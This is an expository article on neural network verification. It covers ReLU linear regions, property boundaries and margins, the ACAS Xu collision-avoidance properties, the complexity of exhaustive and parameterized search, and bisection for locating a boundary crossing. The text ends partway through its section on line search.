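# Finding where a neural network's property changes from true to false, and what the search costs

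## Defining the network, the property and its boundary

A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as the pixels of an image or the readings of a sensor, and computes another list of numbers, such as a score for each possible label. Training adjusts the function until it does well on examples, but this gives no guarantee about other inputs. Some uses need a guarantee. For example, collision-avoidware software on an aircraft should never rate "carry on" as the best action when another plane is close and dead ahead, whatever the exact distance and speeds. A property like this may hold for some inputs and fail for others, and the boundary between them is where it changes from true to false. The best-known example is the decision boundary of a classifier, the surface where the predicted label changes. Neural network verification tries to prove that a property holds for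 every input in a given set, or to find an input where it fails. Related work looks for points on the boundary, measures how far an input lies from it, or traces its whole shape.

### ReLU networks and linear regions

A feedforward network passes its input through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most common activation function today is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), according to *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (Huchette, Muñoz and colleagues, 2025). When its sum is positive, a ReLU neuron is on and outputs the sum. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. A ReLU network is one whose hidden neurons all use ReLU.

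An input's activation pattern is the list of which neurons are on and which are off for that input. A neuron that is on copies its sum, and one that is off outputs zero, so as long as the pattern stays the same, all the layers collapse into a single linear formula, a weighted sum of the input's coordinates plus a constant. The inputs that share a pattern form a convex polyhedron (a polygon in two dimensions), because each neuron contributes one linear inequality (its sum is above zero, or it is not). A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into flat-sided cells, called linear regions, and computes one linear formula on each.

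Authors define "linear region" differently. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) works with six definitions. These can produce different regions because two activation patterns sometimes give the same formula. For example, the network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has two patterns and outputs x under both. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, mention another case, in which a whole layer is off and several neighboring patterns share one formula. The choice of definition hardly matters for locating a boundary, since each pattern always has a single formula.

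### Properties, domains and margins

A property is a yes-or-no condition on the network's output, and the domain is the set of inputs for which it must hold. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2019) defines verification as proving that every input in a bounded domain produces an output that satisfies the property. One of its examples is robustness, where the domain is a small box around a training example, in which each input number may change by at most ε, and the property is that the example's label scores higher than every other label. An input in the domain for which the property fails is called a violation, or counterexample.

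It helps to replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. The margin is a number computed from the output that is positive where the property holds and zero or negative where it fails. For a single linear inequality on the outputs, c·y > b, the margin is c·y − b. Properties with several parts need one more step:

- If every one of several inequalities must hold, take the minimum of their margins. It is positive only when all of them are.
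- If at least one must hold, take the maximum.

Nesting the two covers any combination of "and" and "or". Bunel and colleagues add these operations to the network as extra layers, which works because ReLUs can express them. For example, min(a, b) equals a − ReLU(a − b). The result is still a ReLU network, now with a single output, and the original property holds exactly when that output is positive everywhere in the domain.

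For a classifier and the property "the network predicts class c", the margin is the score of c minus the highest score among the other classes. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018) reverse the sign in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, so a violation in their notation is a value of zero or more. Comparing numbers from two papers therefore requires checking which sign each one uses.

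The property boundary is the set of inputs that have, arbitrarily close by, both inputs where the property is true and inputs where it is false. A ReLU network is continuous, so its margin cannot jump from positive to negative and must be zero on the boundary. A crossing is a single point on the boundary. *On transversality of bent hyperplane arrangements and the topological expressiveness* (Grigsby and Lindsey, 2020) defines the boundary of a classifier in the same way, using a threshold on a network with one output. Inputs with an output above the threshold get the answer yes, those below it get no, and those exactly at it form the decision boundary.

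### An example small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1, so that the domain is the unit square. The network has two hidden neurons, and its output is already the margin:

g = 0.5 − ReLU(x1 − x2) − ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

The property is g > 0. One neuron switches along the diagonal x1 = x2 and the other along the diagonal x1 + x2 = 1. The diagonals cut the square into four triangles that meet at the center, one for each activation pattern.

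| Neuron x1 − x2 | Neuron x1 + x2 − 1 | Triangle | Formula for g | Where g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | left | 0.5 | nowhere |
| on | off | bottom | 0.5 − x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 = 0.5, from (0.5, 0) to (0.75, 0.25) |
| on | on | right | 1.5 − 2·x1 | x1 = 0.75, from (0.75, 0.25) to (0.75, 0.75) |
| off | on | top | 1.5 − x1 − x2 | x1 + x2 = 1.5, from (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 1) |

We get each row by replacing each ReLU that is on with its sum and each ReLU that is off with zero, setting the resulting formula to zero, and keeping only the part of the resulting line that lies inside the triangle. For example, the line x1 = 0.75 runs the full height of the square, but the formula 1.5 − 2·x1 is valid only in the right triangle, so only the middle half of the line belongs to the boundary.

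The pieces join into a line of three segments that runs from (0.5, 0) through (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75) to (0.5, 1). The property holds to the left of the line and fails to the right. It fails on 5/16 of the square: 1/16 in the bottom triangle, 3/16 in the right one and 1/16 in the top one.

*The Geometric Structure of Fully-Connected ReLU Layers* (2023) shows that for a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of d neurons, the decision boundary has 2^d − 2^m linear pieces, where m is the number of neurons that cannot bring the output to zero on their own. In the example, either neuron can do so by reaching 0.5, so m is 0 and the formula confirms that the boundary has 4 − 1 = 3 segments.

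Dingliwal, Pareek and Arora (2020), in *Finding Input Characterizations for Output Properties in ReLU Neural Networks*, draw the same kind of picture for a slightly larger network, with two inputs, four hidden neurons and two outputs, Y0 and Y1. The property is Y0 > Y1. The activation patterns divide the input plane into a "honeycomb" of cells, and a yellow line marks where the property "goes from True to False". This line is where Y0 = Y1. Both outputs are linear within a cell, so the line is straight there and can bend only where it crosses into another cell. Four neurons allow sixteen patterns in principle, but not all of them occur.

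The margin does not measure distance to the boundary. In the worked example, g is 0.5 at both (0, 0.5) and the center of the square, but the nearest crossing is about 0.71 away from (0, 0.5) and only 0.25 away from the center. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019), in *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, warn of the same mistake with classifiers, where some earlier work used the gap between two output probabilities to measure an input's distance from the boundary.

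### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that tells unmanned aircraft whether to turn. For most of its development it used a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers therefore tried replacing the table with 45 neural networks, which together need less than 3 megabytes. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) used these prototype networks to test a new verifier, a program that tries to prove a property or find a violation.

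Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the angle to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use. Every network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. The five outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict (COC), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

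Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties, each with its own domain. In property 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of straight ahead, and flying towards the aircraft. The aircraft's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's is at least 960. Under these conditions, COC must not have the lowest score. A domain can consist of more than one box. Property 6 needs two because it covers intruders on the left or right but not in the sector ahead.

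Written as margins, six of the ten look like this:

| Property | Condition on the scores | Margin | Result in Katz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC is at most 1,500 | 1,500 − COC | held on 41 networks, no answer in time on 4 |
| 2 | COC is not the highest | highest other score − COC | held on 1 network, failed on 35 |
| 3 | COC is not the lowest | COC − lowest other score | held on all 42 networks tested |
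| 5 | strong right is the lowest | lowest other score − strong right | held on the one network tested |
| 7 | neither strong turn is the lowest | lower of the two strong turns − lowest of the other three | no answer in time |
| 8 | COC or weak left is the lowest | lowest of the other three − lower of COC and weak left | failed on the one network tested |

Property 5 is an "and" because strong right must beat all four alternatives, so its margin is the minimum of four differences. Property 3 is an "or" because one lower score is enough to stop COC from being the lowest, so its margin is the maximum of four differences.

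The networks are tiny by current standards but are still used to compare verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) list 186 ACAS Xu problems in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, with properties 1 to 4 checked on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. The time limit was 116 seconds per problem, whereas some of the original runs took days.

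### Folds, domain edges and true classes

Rolnick and Körding use the word "boundary" for something else, the set of inputs where some neuron's sum is exactly zero. These inputs form the folds between linear regions. The slope of the network's output changes at a fold, but the property usually stays true or stays false. In the worked example the folds are the two diagonals. Crossing the diagonal x1 = x2 at (0.25, 0.25) leaves the property true, and crossing the property boundary at (0.75, 0.5) switches no neurons. The folds meet the property boundary only at (0.75, 0.25) and (0.75, 0.75), the two points where the boundary bends. A count of the folds is therefore not a count of the boundary's pieces. *Exact Count of Boundary Pieces of ReLU Classifiers* (2023) counts the flat pieces of the decision boundary, and compares one boundary of 491 pieces with another of 254.

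Whoever states the property chooses the domain, and nothing about the network changes at the domain's edge. On the unit square, g is 0.5 everywhere on the left edge and −0.5 everywhere on the right edge. Without the square, the two outer segments of the boundary would continue forever as rays. They must do so because of a theorem that Grigsby and Lindsey re-prove, which says that if a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer has more neurons than there are inputs, the boundary is either empty or unbounded.

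Conversely, a boundary can exist but lie outside the domain. Bunel and colleagues use a toy network with output −ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(−x1 − x2), inputs between −2 and 2, and the property that the output stays above −5. The lowest output in the domain is −4, at two of its corners, so the property holds throughout. The output reaches −5 only where x1 + x2 is 5 or −5, and those lines lie outside the domain.

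Finally, the network's decision boundary differs from the boundary between the true classes. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a 12-layer network to tell ships from planes in small photographs, and it classified 84% of the test images correctly. About one test image in six therefore lies on the wrong side of the network's decision boundary. A point exactly on that boundary is an image for which the network's two scores tie, but it may look like an ordinary ship to a person.

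Stated properties have the same problem, because people write them. Property 2 failed on 35 ACAS Xu networks, and Katz and colleagues report that this turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, and the property had not allowed for this. For property 8, the network was at fault because it disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace, and the plan was to retrain it. Webb and colleagues describe violations of the ten properties as causing collisions, which is too strong at least for property 2, where the intruder is distant and slow and the worst outcome is a needless turn. A violation proves that the network and the written condition disagree, but someone still has to work out which is wrong.

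### Ties and strict inequalities

The margin is zero on the boundary, so the definition of the property must specify whether zero counts as a pass. Under the strict condition g > 0, it is a violation. Bunel and colleagues follow this convention when they search for a counterexample with an output of zero or less, and so do Webb and colleagues. An earlier version of Bunel's paper, *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017), wrote its properties with ≥, which makes zero a pass. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary treat a tie as neither a pass nor a violation. They call an input a flip point when two or more classes tie for the highest score, and they treat the decision there as indeterminate.

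The choice between g > 0 and g ≥ 0 usually affects only a set with no area. In the worked example, it determines whether the three segments satisfy the property, and the violating share is 5/16 either way. The choice can matter much more when the network has flat regions. Lowering the constant in the example from 0.5 to 0 makes g zero on the whole left triangle and negative everywhere else. Then g > 0 fails on the entire square and has no boundary, while g ≥ 0 holds on a quarter of the square and has a boundary along the folds. Such cases are rare, because a network has finitely many linear regions and so only finitely many thresholds can equal the value of a flat one. But ReLU networks do have flat regions, and people often choose round-number thresholds.

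Compound properties can hide a tie in a less obvious place. Suppose someone writes property 8 as "COC is strictly lowest, or weak left is strictly lowest". When the two tie for lowest, neither half of the sentence is true, so a thin sheet of supposed violations runs through inputs where both winning advisories are allowed. The margin in the table above avoids this by comparing the better of the two permitted advisories with the best of the three forbidden ones. (Rounding adds a blur of its own, as Ladner and colleagues caution: it can tip a margin very close to zero either way.)

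### Four different questions

"Finding the boundary" can mean answering any of four questions, which differ a lot in how much work they take and the kind of result they give.

The most modest goal is to find one crossing. The answer is a point, such as (0.75, 0.5) in the worked example, or in practice two inputs very close together, with the property true at one and false at the other. Because the margin is continuous, every path between a satisfying input and a violating input contains a crossing. However, a search that finds no crossing does not prove that none exists.

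Proving that a region contains no crossing is the verifier's job, and the answer is a proof, a counterexample or, as with property 7, a timeout. Verifiers work from the negation of the property. The usual encoding, which *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) illustrates on a network with three ReLUs, is a list of linear inequalities on the inputs and output plus one constraint for each ReLU. For the worked example the list would be:

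- 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x2 ≤ 1
- b1 = x1 − x2 and b2 = x1 + x2 − 1
- f1 = ReLU(b1) and f2 = ReLU(b2)
- g = 0.5 − f1 − f2 and g ≤ 0

The input (1, 0) satisfies everything on the list, with g = −0.5, so the property fails. Solvers report this as SAT, for "satisfiable", while UNSAT means the property holds throughout the region. A region can contain no crossing even though the property doesn't hold there. For example, the strip of the square where x1 is at least 0.8 has no crossing because the property fails everywhere in it. "No crossing" and "the property holds" are equivalent only when the region is in one piece and the property holds at some point in it.

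A third possibility is to start from a particular input and find the distance to the nearest crossing, usually along with the point that attains it. This distance is the critical radius, and the property holds at every input closer than that. The radius depends on how one measures distance. Katz and colleagues used the largest change in any single input number, and for one of the ACAS Xu inputs they tried, they placed the critical radius between 0.025 and 0.05.

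Mapping the whole boundary returns every flat piece and how the pieces join. In the worked example, the pieces are the three segments. A complete map answers the other three questions and also gives quantities that their answers don't. One is the violating share, the probability that an input drawn uniformly from the square violates the property, which is 5/16 here. Webb and colleagues estimate this kind of probability by sampling, without a map. That number may be more useful to someone who already knows that violations exist and needs to know how common they are.

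## Estimating the cost of an exhaustive search

The most direct way to answer any of these four questions is to check every case. How much computation this takes depends on what counts as a case. The three natural choices are the points of a grid, the activation patterns of the neurons, and the linear regions.

### Grid points

A grid search picks v values for each of the d inputs and runs the network on every combination, which takes v^d evaluations. An ACAS Xu network has five inputs, so 100 values per input means 100^5 = 10^10 evaluations. A computer that does a million evaluations per second finishes in under three hours. A network that takes a 32-by-32-pixel color photograph has 3,072 inputs. With two values per input, the search takes 2^3072 evaluations, or about 10^925.

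In the worked example, 3,276 of the 10,201 points on a 101 by 101 grid violate the property. This is 32.1%, close to the true share of 31.25%. A grid search checks only the grid points, so it can miss a small patch of violations between them. Ruling this out requires a limit on how fast the margin g can change. Here, moving each input by at most t changes g by at most 2t. Every point of the square is within 0.005 of some grid point in each input, so g there is within 0.01 of its value at that grid point. Wherever the grid values are all above 0.01, the property also holds between the grid points.

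A limit like this is called a Lipschitz constant. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) proves that computing the smallest valid constant is NP-hard (explained below), even for networks with one hidden layer. An overestimate also works, but it requires a finer grid, and halving the spacing multiplies the number of points by about 2^d.

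### Activation patterns and linear regions

For a ReLU network, an exhaustive search can avoid gaps by solving one linear program per activation pattern. A linear program minimizes a linear formula under linear inequalities, and it can find the lowest margin within a pattern because the margin is linear there. Each program can be solved in polynomial time, meaning time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size. The worked example has four patterns, and the lowest margins are 0.5 in the left triangle and −0.5 in each of the others.

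An ACAS Xu network has 300 neurons, so there are 2^300 possible on/off patterns, or about 2 × 10^90. Most of them occur for no input. For instance, if one neuron computes ReLU(x) and another computes ReLU(x − 1), the second is never on while the first is off.

Listing only the patterns that occur takes less computation, and Froese and colleagues describe how to do it one layer at a time. Each neuron in the first hidden layer switches along a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three). If the layer has n neurons, their hyperplanes cut the d-dimensional input space into at most about n^d cells. Within each cell, the sums in the second layer are also linear in the input, so that layer's neurons cut the cell into at most about n^d smaller ones. The algorithm keeps the cells that have some volume and moves on to the next layer. A network with l layers, of which l − 1 are hidden, has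 at most on the order of n^((l−1)d) linear regions.

An ACAS Xu network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, so l is 7 and the bound is 50^30, about 10^51. This bound is loose, because 50 hyperplanes in five dimensions make at most about 2.4 million cells, and the sixth power of that is about 2 × 10^38. Solving either number of linear programs is infeasible.

### Typical networks have far fewer regions

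Some networks have exponentially many regions. One construction uses 3n + 4 neurons to produce a sawtooth function with 2^n teeth, so 94 neurons are enough for a billion teeth. However, *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) shows that adding slight random noise to the weights and biases removes most of the teeth.

Hanin and Rolnick then prove that for a network with random initial weights, the average number of regions along a line segment grows only in proportion to the number of neurons. Each layer does not multiply the number of regions, because a typical neuron's sum does not rise and fall often enough along a line to cross its threshold many times. Each neuron therefore adds a roughly constant number of folds. They also counted regions while training networks to read handwritten digits with 95–98% accuracy. The number along a line started close to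 the number of neurons, dipped early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value.

For the whole input space, *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) bounds the average number of patterns at initialization by the number of neurons raised to the power d, the input dimension, regardless of depth. In the paper's experiments, the bound remained a good description during training, even on memorization tasks that should produce as many patterns as possible. For an ACAS Xu network, the bound is 300^5, or about 2.4 × 10^12. This is a rough guide because the theorem applies to an average over random networks, while an ACAS Xu network is a single trained network.

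The table puts the counts side by side. The last column imagines the ACAS Xu hidden layers attached to a small color image.

| Count | Worked example | ACAS Xu network | Same hidden layers, 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 2 values per input | 4 | 32 | 10^925 |
| Grid, 100 values per input | 10^4 | 10^10 | 10^6,144 |
| Activation patterns | 4 | 10^90 | 10^90 |
| Region bound, n^((l−1)d) | 4 | 10^51 | above the number of patterns |
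| Typical regions, neurons^d | 4 | 10^12 | above the number of patterns |

Counting regions instead of patterns therefore helps a lot with five inputs, but it doesn't help with 3,072 inputs, where the region bounds exceed 2^300.

### Searching every quantized state

A grid search amounts to a proof if the grid includes every possible input. In principle it always can, because computers store numbers with finitely many digits. But a standard 32-bit number has 2^32 possible values, so five of them have about 10^48 combinations. The search becomes feasible when the system rounds its readings to coarse steps, called quantization, before passing them to the network.

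*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) uses quantized states to check the ACAS Xu networks in a closed loop, where each advisory turns the aircraft and so changes the next input. Its method, backreachability, starts from the states in which the aircraft collide, finds the quantized states that lead to them one step earlier, and repeats. The networks turned out to be unsafe. In one encounter, traced second by second, the distance to the intruder falls from about 4,208 to 1,787 feet over eleven steps, the advisory changes from weak right to strong right, and the system switches among four of the 45 networks.

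The ten properties of Katz and colleagues each concern a single output, so checking them cannot establish whether a sequence of advisories ends in a collision. With quantization, a proof covers only the rounded system, and a collision found in that system must be replayed without rounding before it counts as a failure of the original system.

### Why finding a violation is NP-complete

We can use complexity theory to assess whether a cleverer method would avoid this counting in the worst case. The yes-or-no problem here is whether a violation exists. A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is both in NP and NP-hard. Unless P = NP, which few researchers expect, no polynomial-time algorithm solves every instance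 of an NP-complete problem.

The obvious certificate that a property fails is an input that violates it. Katz and colleagues used this certificate in their 2017 proof but left a gap, because they did not show that some violating input has few enough digits to write down. In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2021) instead use the activation pattern, which takes one bit per neuron and can be checked with a single linear program. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit. Their extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (2022), also closes the gap in the 2017 proof, because a linear program of this kind has a solution with few digits if it has any solution.

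For NP-hardness, the proof translates a problem called 3-SAT into a network. A 3-SAT formula has true-or-false variables and a list of clauses, each joining three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Sälzer and Lange use this example:

(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3)

The translation has five steps:

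1. Give the network one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false.
2. Replace "not X" by 1 − x.
3. For a clause with values a, b and c, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). This is 0 if all three are 0, and 1 if at least one is 1.
4. Add up the clauses. In the example, the sum is 3 when the assignment makes the whole formula true, and less otherwise.
5. Exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1.

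The translation fails without step 5. For example, three variables can form eight different clauses, depending on which variables are negated. No assignment satisfies a formula containing all eight, because every assignment makes one of them false. But if all three inputs are 0.5, a + b + c is 1.5 in every clause and the sum over the clauses is 8, as if they were all true.

To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues computed ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) for a small ε and required the result to lie between 0 and ε. Sälzer and Lange noticed that this excludes nothing. An input of 2ε gives 0 and passes, and so does everything else between 0 and 1. They replaced the expression by ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues later repaired this step in a different way.)

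The whole translation fits into one hidden layer. For n variables and m clauses, the output is

y = Σ [ReLU(½ − x_i) + ReLU(x_i − ½)] − Σ ReLU(1 − a_j − b_j − c_j)

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each variable contributes at most ½, and only if it is 0 or 1. A clause subtracts something if it is false. So y reaches n/2 at the satisfying assignments and nowhere else. As a margin, this is g = n/2 − y, and the property g > 0 fails precisely at those assignments. In the example, the input (0, 1, 0, 1) gives g = 0, a violation. Changing the last input to 0 makes the third clause false and raises g to 1.

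These violations are isolated points where the margin is zero, but the problem is hard even without such ties. If no assignment satisfies the formula and each clause uses three different variables, g is at least 1 on the entire domain. The property g > 0.5 is therefore just as hard to check, and its violations fill small regions around the satisfying corners.

Formulas like these are useful for testing verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues list a benchmark called sat_relu among those in the 2026 competition. Restricting the network does not make the problem much easier either. Sälzer and Lange show that it stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is one of three values, one negative, one zero and one positive. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove NP-completeness for networks with four inputs and at most four neurons per layer. Their networks store a long string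 of bits as a single base-4 number, using only the digits 1 and 3, and read it off over many layers. One of the four coordinates records whether an input contained any other digit.

### Why counting violations is #P-complete

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The #DNN-Verification Problem* that counting violations is #P-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in #P, the class of problems that involve counting the certificates of an NP problem.

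Their proof uses the 3-SAT translation again. Satisfying assignments and violations correspond one to one, so counting the violations also counts the satisfying assignments, which is a known #P-complete problem. In the example above, each clause rules out two of the sixteen assignments, with no overlap, leaving ten satisfying assignments and therefore ten violations. A translation that only preserved the yes-or-no answer would not be enough, since it might turn one assignment into many violations.

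Marzari and colleagues assume that inputs take finitely many values. Without this assumption, the number of violations is often infinite. Even if there are only ten, they have no volume in a continuous input space, so the violating share is zero, just as it would be with no violations. Their exact counter needed over three hours for small networks with two inputs and did not finish within a day for those with five.

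### How the cost grows with inputs and layers

NP-completeness covers networks of every shape, so it doesn't rule out a fast algorithm for networks with few inputs. For a fixed number of inputs d and a fixed number of layers, listing the regions takes polynomial time, since n^((l−1)d) is then a fixed power of the width n. But that power grows with d. An algorithm that takes time f(d) · N^c would be much better, where N is the size of the network's description, f is any function, and c is the same for every d. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT. For example, with a width of 1,000 and five inputs, n^5 is 10^15, while 2^5 · n^2 is 32 million.

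Clique is the standard example of a problem that seems not to be FPT. The problem is to decide whether a graph contains k nodes that are all joined to each other, and trying every group of k nodes among n takes about n^k steps. The class W[1] contains the problems that translate into Clique with a new parameter bounded by a function of the old one alone. W[2] contains W[1], W[3] contains W[2], and so on. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard as Clique, so it is not FPT unless Clique is.

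Froese and colleagues prove that for a network with l layers, deciding whether the output is ever positive is W[l−1]-hard with d as the parameter, so one hidden layer is enough for W[1]-hardness. If the network outputs −g, this is the search for an input with a negative margin. With depth as the parameter instead, the problem is hard for every level of the W hierarchy, even with a single input.

The construction starts from Multicolored Clique, a variant of the clique problem in which the nodes have k colors and the clique must contain one node of each color. The network has only k inputs, one per color. Each node has its own whole number, and setting an input to that number chooses the node. The output increases by 1 for each input that matches a node of the right color, and by 1 for each pair of inputs whose sum matches an edge.

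This works only if the sum identifies the edge, so the numbers come from a Sidon set, in which all pairwise sums differ. Suppose the red nodes have the numbers 1 and 2, and the blue nodes 4 and 8. The possible sums are 5, 6, 9 and 10, so a sum of 6 can only come from the nodes numbered 2 and 4. With k colors, the maximum output is k + k(k−1)/2 if the graph has a clique of the required kind, and at least 1 less if it doesn't. For three colors, the maximum is 6 with such a clique and at most 5 without one.

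W[1]-hardness alone does not rule out an algorithm that takes time such as N^√d, which for 100 inputs would be N^10 instead of N^100. To rule this out, Froese and colleagues used the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed in 1999. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm solves 3-SAT with n variables in time 2^o(n), where o(n) is any function that grows more slowly than n. It follows that no algorithm solves Multicolored Clique on a graph with n nodes and k colors in time ρ(k) · n^o(k), for any computable function ρ. Since the network has one input per color, no algorithm solves verification in time ρ(d) · N^o(d) either. Listing all the regions is therefore essentially optimal if the hypothesis holds.

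### What fell in October 2026

Froese and colleagues finished this version of their paper in September 2026. On October 26, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the hypothesis, and Anthropic independently published another that month. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the new running time for 3-SAT as

2^O(n · log log n / √log n)

*Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) gives a slightly looser form, with a power of log log n in place of log log n. The exponent grows only slightly more slowly than n. If we use base-2 logarithms and set the hidden constant to 1, the exponent is about 970,000 for a million variables. The improvement matters for theory but would not make any verifier noticeably faster. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, so the analogous hypothesis for counting is also false.

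| Statement about verification | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a violation is NP-complete | none | stands |
| Counting violations on discrete inputs is #P-complete | none | stands |
| With l layers, it is W[l−1]-hard in d | none | stands |
| No algorithm takes time f(d) · N^c | FPT ≠ W[1] | stands if the assumption is true |
| No algorithm takes time ρ(d) · N^o(d) | Exponential Time Hypothesis | lost its proof, but may still be true |

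The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies FPT ≠ W[1], but nobody has proved the converse, so refuting the hypothesis leaves FPT ≠ W[1] open. Only the last row of the table is affected. The new algorithms remove the reason for thinking that there is no faster way to verify a network with few inputs, but they do not provide one.

Brunner and colleagues propose returning to an older conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis of Stearns and Hunt (1990). They prove it is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms do not contradict this, because their exponent eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every such ε as n grows.

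Brunner and colleagues also give a rule for carrying the hypothesis over to other problems, which applies if the translation from 3-SAT does not enlarge the formula too much. It applies here because the one-layer network above has only 2n + m neurons for n variables and m clauses. Under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, no verifier can guarantee an answer in time 2^(h^0.99), times a polynomial, for every network with h neurons, so trying all 2^h patterns is close to the best running time that can be guaranteed. This is an inference, as the paper does not discuss neural networks.

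### Rebuilding the bound on the number of inputs

The Satisfiability Hypothesis cannot restore the bound in terms of d, because it does not distinguish exponents that differ by a logarithmic factor. Szeider has proposed a separate conjecture for such cases, the k × k Clique Hypothesis. The task is to find a clique with one node from each row in a graph whose nodes form a k × k grid. Trying all k^k choices takes 2^O(k log k) time, and the conjecture is that no algorithm runs in 2^o(k log k) time. According to Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, Szeider shows that the conjecture would rule out F(k) · n^o(k) time for Clique, for any computable function F, and would imply FPT ≠ W[1].

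That appears to be enough to rebuild the lost bound:

1. Suppose some algorithm verifies networks with one hidden layer in time ρ(d) · N^o(d).
2. Take any graph with n nodes in which we want a clique of size k. Make k copies of every node, one in each color, and join two copies of different colors if the original nodes were joined. The new graph has a multicolored clique if and only if the old one has a clique of size k.
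3. Apply the construction of Froese and colleagues. The resulting network has k inputs, and its size is polynomial in kn.
4. The supposed algorithm now solves Clique in time F(k) · n^o(k), which contradicts the k × k Clique Hypothesis.

The same bound follows for any larger fixed number of layers, since extra layers can pass values along unchanged. This too is an inference. Froese and colleagues wrote before the refutation, and Molter recovers bounds mostly for problems about graphs. Froese and colleagues also had a bound for growing depth with a fixed number of inputs, but it comes from a different construction, which would need a separate check.

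Going through ordinary Clique works because F(k) can be any computable function. One could instead turn a k × k grid directly into a network, since the grid is already a multicolored graph with rows as colors. But ρ(d) might be something like 2^(d²), and then there would be no contradiction because this is larger than the k^k cost of trying everything.

It is unclear how far the new hypothesis can be trusted. Molter explains that direct translations of k × k Clique into SAT have clauses that are too long, or too many variables, for the new algorithms to help. A more direct use of the same method works only if few pairs of rows contain a missing edge. Brunner and colleagues add that a recent faster algorithm for Clique improves only the constant in the exponent. Still, the new hypothesis has had only a few weeks of scrutiny, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis lasted 27 years before it was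 refuted.

### Why this does not predict the time for a given network

These hardness results all concern the worst case over every network of a given kind. The proofs use networks built by hand to encode logic puzzles, which are quite different from trained networks. An NP-complete problem can have many easy instances, and none of these theorems implies that a particular trained network is a hard instance. The results also describe how search time grows with size, so they don't determine how long a search takes at any given size.

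The size of the search also depends on the domain. In the worked example, let x1 range from 0 to 0.4 and x2 from 0.4 to 0.6. Both neurons are off throughout this rectangle, so g is 0.5 everywhere and no search is needed. In a larger network, a small domain can also fix most neurons as on or off. If only 20 of 300 neurons can still switch, at most 2^20 patterns remain, about a million instead of 10^90.

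The search can also end early if it finds a violation. The formulas above give the same count for all 45 ACAS Xu networks. But when Marzari and colleagues ran a verifier on property 2, it took about 8 seconds on each of three networks that violate the property, and 74 and 85 seconds on two that satisfy it.

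## Finding one crossing with line search, gradients and sampling

Finding one crossing can take as few as ten runs of the network once we know an input where the property holds and another where it fails. Finding an input where it fails is often harder.

### Bisection along a line

Suppose the property holds at one end of a line segment and fails at the other. Bisection runs the network at the midpoint and keeps the half whose ends still differ, since that half must contain a crossing. After k runs, a segment of length L has shrunk to L/2^k, so locating a crossing to within ε takes log2(L/ε) runs, rounded up.

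In the worked example, the property holds at (0.25, 0.5) and fails at (1, 0.5). The segment has length 0.75, and log2(0.75/0.001) is about 9.6, so 10 runs bring the error under 0.001. The x1 values of the first four midpoints are about 0.625, 0.813, 0.719 and 0.766. The property holds at the first and third and fails at the second and fourth, so the crossing lies between 0.719 and 0.766. The exact value is 0.75.

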